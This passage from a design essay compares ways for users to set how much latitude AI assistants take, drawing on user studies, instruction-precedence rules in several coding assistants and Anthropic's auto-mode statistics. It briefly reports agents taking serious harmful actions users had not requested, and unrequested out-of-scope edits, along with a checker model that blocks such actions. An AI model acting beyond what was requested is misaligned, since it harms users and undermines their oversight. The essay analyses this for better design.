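The best evidence from real people concerns permission rather than latitude. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each person answered 20 questions about which of their data the assistant could share with tools for tasks such as travel booking, banking and fitness tracking. The researchers then built a system to predict each person's standing decisions ("always share" or "never share"). It combined a language model that read the person's earlier decisions with a recommender that looked for people who had decided similarly.

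| Earlier questions the system could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 66.9% |
| 1 to 4 | 77.7% |
| 2 to 8 | 82.1% |
| 3 to 12 | 83.7% |
| 4 to 16 | 85.1% |

The first few questions improved accuracy by 10.8 percentage points, more than all the later ones combined. One question could involve several kinds of data, so one to four questions gave the system roughly eight decisions per person. This fits partial pooling, where early observations reduce the error most. The early gain also suggests that much of what the system learned was general, because a few answers about some areas of life helped it predict decisions in others. Among participants, 73.4% allowed a similar share of requests in all or nearly all of the areas they answered about.

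The 66.9% accuracy is a poor measure of how well shared defaults can work. Without a person's earlier decisions, the system relied on their age, education, gender and stated attitudes to AI and privacy. People allowed 69.3% of the requests in the data, so always predicting "allow" would have been slightly more accurate. A separate default for each kind of data might have been more accurate still, at least for some kinds. Nearly everyone made the same decision about their music listening history, while people were almost evenly split over their account credentials.

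An assistant could use this difference to choose what to ask a new user about latitude. If almost everyone wants unusual ideas in a brainstorm, it would learn little by asking about that. It would learn much more by asking about a task that divides people, perhaps whether to fix other bugs it finds while fixing one. The permission system's confidence was also a partial guide to its accuracy. On the quarter of requests where it was most confident, it was right 94.4% of the time, so an assistant could follow the system's predictions on those requests and ask the user about the rest.

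A little personal data doesn't help everyone, however. Wu and colleagues describe one participant who mostly shared data for smart home devices, travel and health, but mostly refused to for social life, finance and shopping. The system predicted this person's decisions with only 49.0% accuracy. The researchers suspect that it saw more decisions from one group of areas and generalized from them to the other, which would be spillover in a real person's preferences. Asking one question about each of the six areas would have helped more than asking six about a single area, such as travel.

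## Letting users set latitude by project, mode or task

A user can also tell the assistant how much latitude she wants and where. If the developer at the online shop writes "change only what I ask for" and attaches it to the payment folder, the assistant doesn't have to infer her preference for payment code from observations or work out how much of that caution to carry over to product names. But she has to know what she wants, find the right place to record it and remember that it is there.

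Current assistants let users state how much latitude they want in four places: instructions for the whole account, instructions for one project or folder, a mode for the current session, and the request itself. Few assistants have a setting specifically for latitude, so users approximate one with written instructions and with modes designed mainly for permissions.

### Where assistants keep instructions

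Claude Code keeps fixed values, such as the mode in which a session starts, in settings files. When these conflict, Anthropic ranks them in this order, from strongest to weakest:

1. The organisation's managed settings
2. Options the user enters when starting the session
3. The user's own settings for the project
4. The team's shared settings for the project
5. The user's settings for all projects

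Written instructions, in files called CLAUDE.md, work differently because Claude reads every file that applies, starting with the broadest. A team can also attach rules to a folder so that they load only when Claude opens a file there. A project's rules take priority over a user's general ones but don't replace them. Anthropic warns that if two rules contradict each other, Claude may choose between them arbitrarily.

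The closest thing to a latitude setting in Claude Code is an "output style" called Proactive, which tells Claude to start work immediately and make reasonable assumptions about routine decisions instead of asking. It doesn't change permissions, so the same approval prompts still appear. Choosing it from the menu saves it for one user in one project. Users can also write their own styles, but these can leave out Claude Code's standard instructions on limiting the scope of changes unless the user adds a line to keep them. Someone who only wanted a friendlier tone could accidentally change Claude's latitude.

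ChatGPT has account-wide instructions and separate ones for each project. According to OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT*, a project's instructions override the account-wide ones. This makes it hard to store a user offset. If Ben's account-wide instruction is "take a bit more initiative than usual", a project's instructions can replace it rather than add to it. In a shared project, ChatGPT doesn't use members' own instructions, so Ana and Ben get the same level of latitude.

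Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, combines a user's general instructions with those for the repository and its folders. The instructions closest to the folder where the session starts take priority. OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* gives the example of a payments folder with its own rules. A developer who starts Codex in that folder gets those rules. If she starts it at the top of the repository and asks for the same change, her starting instructions won't include them, because Codex doesn't check folders below the one where it starts.

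The order in which GitHub Copilot prioritises instructions depends on the version. GitHub's general guidance gives personal instructions the highest priority. For the editor, Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files* puts instructions pinned to the conversation first, followed by rules for particular files, the repository and the organisation. The command-line version combines personal and repository files, and GitHub defines no general order between them. "Feel free to tidy up" in a developer's personal instructions could therefore override a project's "change only what I ask for" in one version and be overridden by it in another.

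### Tracing one payment request

Suppose the developer asks Claude Code to raise the payment timeout from ten seconds to thirty, and these settings and instructions are in place:

| Where | What it contains | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Her settings for all projects | Use the Proactive style | Applies, because no project file sets a style |
| Her settings for all projects | Start in manual mode, which asks before most actions | Loses to the shop's setting |
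| The shop's shared settings | Start in plan mode, which proposes changes before making them | Applies |
| Her general instructions | "Fix small problems you notice" | Claude reads this at the start |
| The shop's rule for payment files | "Change only what the request names" | Claude reads this when it opens the payment file |

The settings start the session in plan mode with the Proactive style, but it is less certain which instruction the model will follow. The shop's rule should take precedence over her general instruction, but the model has read both, so its plan might include rewriting the error handling. She would see this in the plan and could reject it.

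If she adds "change nothing else" to the request, the wording supports the shop's rule. She could remove the conflict permanently by changing her general instruction to "fix small problems you notice, except in payment code".

A colleague who uses Claude Code's extension for the VS Code editor could get a different result from the same shared files because, according to Anthropic, the extension ignores a project's starting mode. The colleague's session would normally start in auto mode instead, where a second model checks actions so the user doesn't have to approve each one. The same request might then lead straight to an edit.

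### The case for a setting per task

In *The Autonomy Toggle*, a May 2026 blog post on tianpan.co, Tian Pan argues that products should store autonomy settings by type of task rather than by user. Someone who wants an agent to sort their inbox aggressively may also want to confirm every invoice approval by hand. A high setting for both tasks would be dangerous for the invoices, while a low one would make sorting the inbox tedious.

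Pan proposes four modes, each with the same meaning throughout a product. In "show me", the agent only describes what it would do. In "ask me", it waits for approval before each step. In "do it and show me", it acts and immediately offers a way to undo the action. In "do it and tell me later", it acts and reports what it did in a periodic summary. The product stores one mode for each type of task, and changing the mode for one type doesn't affect the others. New types of task usually start with the most cautious mode, because an unwanted action does more harm than an unwanted question. For actions it can't reverse, the agent is limited to "show me" or "ask me".

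The invoice example is a good argument against one absolute setting, but not against a user offset from each task's default, since most people probably want more caution with invoices than with sorting email. The example is also mostly about permission rather than latitude. A question about latitude would be whether "deal with this invoice" allows the agent to dispute a charge the user hadn't noticed.

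Pan also argues that the user should choose because only the user knows their risk tolerance, expertise, deadlines and trust in the system. That is a good reason to offer a setting, but users don't always know how risky a request is, as in Liu and colleagues' checkout example.

### A control that people understood but wanted exceptions to

Khan, Ali and Huang (2026), in *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, tested a control with three settings. Their assistant watches the user's screen, listens to what they say and can offer help unprompted. Each setting limits how much initiative it may take. Under Assist, it may help directly, ask first or stay silent. Under Ask, it may ask or stay silent, and under Silence, it waits for the user to request help.

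Sixteen people used the assistant to explore a public dashboard about fatal police use of force. They reviewed its decisions, tried the controls and chose the settings they would want on their own computers. Seven chose Assist, four chose Ask and two chose Silence. The other three described preferences that depended on the context.

All 16 agreed that they understood how the setting would affect the assistant, but several wanted exceptions to their own choice. One person who chose Silence still wanted the assistant to step in if they were "completely misinterpreting the data". Another chose Ask but would switch to Silence when working with teammates. Two of those who did not choose just one setting wanted direct help with unfamiliar material but preferred the assistant to ask once they were more confident.

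These exceptions depend on how serious a mistake would be, who else is present and how much the user knows, so a menu of task types wouldn't capture them. But everyone worked on the same dashboard, so they had little reason to think about differences between types of task.

A ceiling could be useful for latitude too. If a user sets latitude to 8 as a target, the assistant will take too much freedom with payment code. If 8 is a ceiling, the assistant can interpret brainstorming requests freely and still stay literal in payment code, provided it can tell when to hold back. The ceiling would not stop the assistant from choosing the wrong level below 8.

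Participants also disagreed about whether their feedback should affect the assistant's later decisions. One wanted to tell the assistant "Don't stay silent next time", while another objected when an earlier complaint seemed to affect a later decision. An assistant that treats every complaint as a lasting preference would satisfy only the first participant.

The study can't show how long these choices would last, because each person took part in only one session of about 90 minutes. Everyone also started with Assist, so some of the seven who chose it may have done so only because it was the default. The setting controls when the assistant joins in, not how freely it interprets a request.

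### How many people change a default?

Pan writes that most users never touch settings, but gives no figures. Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that many developers do change their permissions. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let Claude Code run certain commands without asking, and many of these rules would allow almost any command. 62% had used a mode that skips permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about a command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips prompts.

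Fewer people might change a latitude setting than change permission settings in a coding agent. Permission prompts interrupt users and offer a "don't ask again" option, so people can change the setting at the moment it annoys them. If latitude is too low, a user who asks for product names gets ten dull ones and may not realise that a setting could help. People who run coding agents from a command line are probably also more comfortable with settings than most users.

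An experiment could measure how strongly a default affects the latitude users choose. Researchers could randomly start half of a product's new users at a level of 3 and the other half at 6. If the two groups' average settings after a month were 4 and 5.5, half of the original gap would remain. Because assignment was random, that gap would reflect the default rather than a difference in what the two groups wanted.

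### When approval becomes a habit

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic. Most of these actions are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. To test how well people review prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 13.6% of testers rejected it, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

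Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these figures compare different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. The testers also weren't working on their own code and had less to lose. Even so, their approvals were a poor guide to whether a command was safe.

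On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team subscriptions, and it later extended the change to every plan. Users who had pinned another mode kept it, although some of those with a different default saw a prompt offering to switch them.

From that date, the company's choice of mode changed sessions for users who hadn't chosen a setting, even if their own preferences had stayed the same. A pinned setting protects users from this, but an offset doesn't. If Ben asks for "a bit more initiative than usual", his level moves whenever the company changes what is usual.

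The change is much weaker evidence about latitude, because auto mode mainly affects who checks an action, not how freely Claude interprets the request. Users could still see freer interpretation in some cases, because auto mode encourages Claude to keep working without asking clarifying questions. The model that checks Claude's actions blocks those that go beyond the request, so interpretation could be less free in other cases.

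Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. A serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But an unwanted tidy-up wouldn't count as serious harm, so the comparison doesn't show which mode gives users the latitude they prefer.

Users reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. A plan shows how Claude has interpreted the whole request, while a permission prompt usually concerns one action, so rejected plans are better evidence of how much latitude users want. Some of those plans may just have been bad, and people who ask for a plan probably intend to examine it. But users are better placed to catch unwanted additions in a plan than in a permission prompt.

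This difference matters for Pan's method of learning defaults, which offers more autonomy to users who approve everything without changes in their first ten interactions. If every permission prompt had a 97% chance of approval, about 74% of users would approve ten in a row. At the approval rate for plans, fewer than 1% would. Ten approved commands are therefore weak evidence about a user, much weaker than ten approved plans.

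Anthropic still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Users have to remember to make this exception to Anthropic's new default.

### Forgotten modes and outdated settings

A *mode error* is an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the active one. The psychologist Donald Norman described such errors in the early 1980s. Nadine Sarter and David Woods later studied them among airline pilots, whose cockpit systems can change mode without a direct command.

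Users can make similar mistakes in Claude Code. Pressing Shift and Tab normally leaves plan mode, but if a plan is waiting for approval, the same keys approve it, so Anthropic tells users to press Escape first. Approving a plan also takes the session out of plan mode. A developer who approves a plan for one change to the payment code and then asks for another change might expect a second plan, but Claude can start editing straight away. The status bar shows the current mode, but she might not look at it.

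A forgotten latitude mode would be harder to notice, because ten literal product names look much like ten unimaginative ones. But a mode can still be better than a compromise. The developer wants level 1 for her payment code and level 8 for her prototype, so a compromise of 4.5 has a squared error of 12.25 on both. Switching between the two levels has no error when she remembers to switch and an error of 49 when she forgets, so it is better on average if she forgets on fewer than a quarter of requests. Since forgetting is more dangerous with payment code, the free mode could end automatically when she opens a payment file.

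Claude Code also lets users ask for a plan on a single request by typing "/plan" before it. An instruction written into one request is less likely to affect a later session, but the user has to repeat it.

Stored settings can also become outdated. When a user clicks "don't ask again" for a command, Claude Code saves the approval for that project, so a hurried choice can last for months. Codex lets users temporarily replace their general instructions with an override file, which stays in force until they remove it. Because the override suspends everything in the ordinary file, a user who adds "make no extra changes this week" could also lose unrelated preferences.

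A correction to an old setting may not apply everywhere. OpenAI says that changes to ChatGPT's account-wide instructions affect only future conversations. Anthropic advises users to review their instruction files periodically and remove outdated or conflicting rules. Reviewing them is easier if each rule includes its reason, as in "tidy freely, because this service has thorough tests".

### Comparing four designs

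Task defaults with an offset fit Ana and Ben's invented preferences better than one absolute setting per user. The defaults with an offset had an error of 0 in the parallel case and 2 in the crossed case, compared with 6 and 4 for the absolute setting.

The error for project-level settings depends on what each project contains. Suppose Ana and Ben each keep production fixes and email in one project and brainstorming in another, and choose the best level for each project. The error is then 1.5 for each user. If every project contains an equal mix of all three tasks, project settings are no better than an absolute setting per user, with errors of 6 for Ana and 4 for Ben. If the tasks are divided as in the first example but Ana and Ben have to share the settings, the errors are 2.5 for Ana and 4.5 for Ben.

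The ratings below are judgments based on these examples and the evidence about how people use settings. A wrong guess can mean choosing a bad value or matching a request to the wrong task or project.

| Design | Fit | Effort | Predictability | Damage from a wrong guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One absolute setting | Poor if tasks differ much | Low: one choice | Medium: one level everywhere, but its effects differ by task | High: a level chosen for brainstorming also applies to payment code |
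| Task defaults with a user offset | Good if users agree on how tasks compare | Low: one choice | Medium: the company can change the defaults | Usually low: a small offset can't move any task far from its default |
| Project-level settings | Good for projects with one kind of work, poor for mixed ones | Medium: one choice per project | High if the user knows which project and rules are active | Medium: limited to one project, which may include payment code |
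| Full per-task settings | Best if the user sets them all correctly | High: perhaps twenty choices | Medium: the user and assistant must classify a request the same way | Low for one wrong value, but high if the assistant mistakes payment code for brainstorming |

The low damage rating for an offset depends on good defaults. Even with those, an offset would not protect the two novelists from the earlier example, who wanted the opposite of everyone else. They would need a way to replace the default for a particular task, which takes only one or two extra settings per person.

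A product can combine these designs without giving users a list of twenty settings. It could start with task defaults and an optional offset, then ask about scope when a user corrects something. If the developer undoes an unrequested change to the payment function, the assistant could ask whether the correction applies "just this once", "in payment code" or "everywhere". The answer would record the scope, which the memory systems in Li and colleagues' tests often lost.

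"Just this once" should be the default, because people may click through this question as quickly as they do permission prompts. A user who wanted a broader rule would have to correct the assistant again, but an accidental click wouldn't restrict her next brainstorm. When a saved rule affects a later response, the assistant could say so with a line such as "I left the error handling alone because of your rule for payment code", with a link to change the rule.
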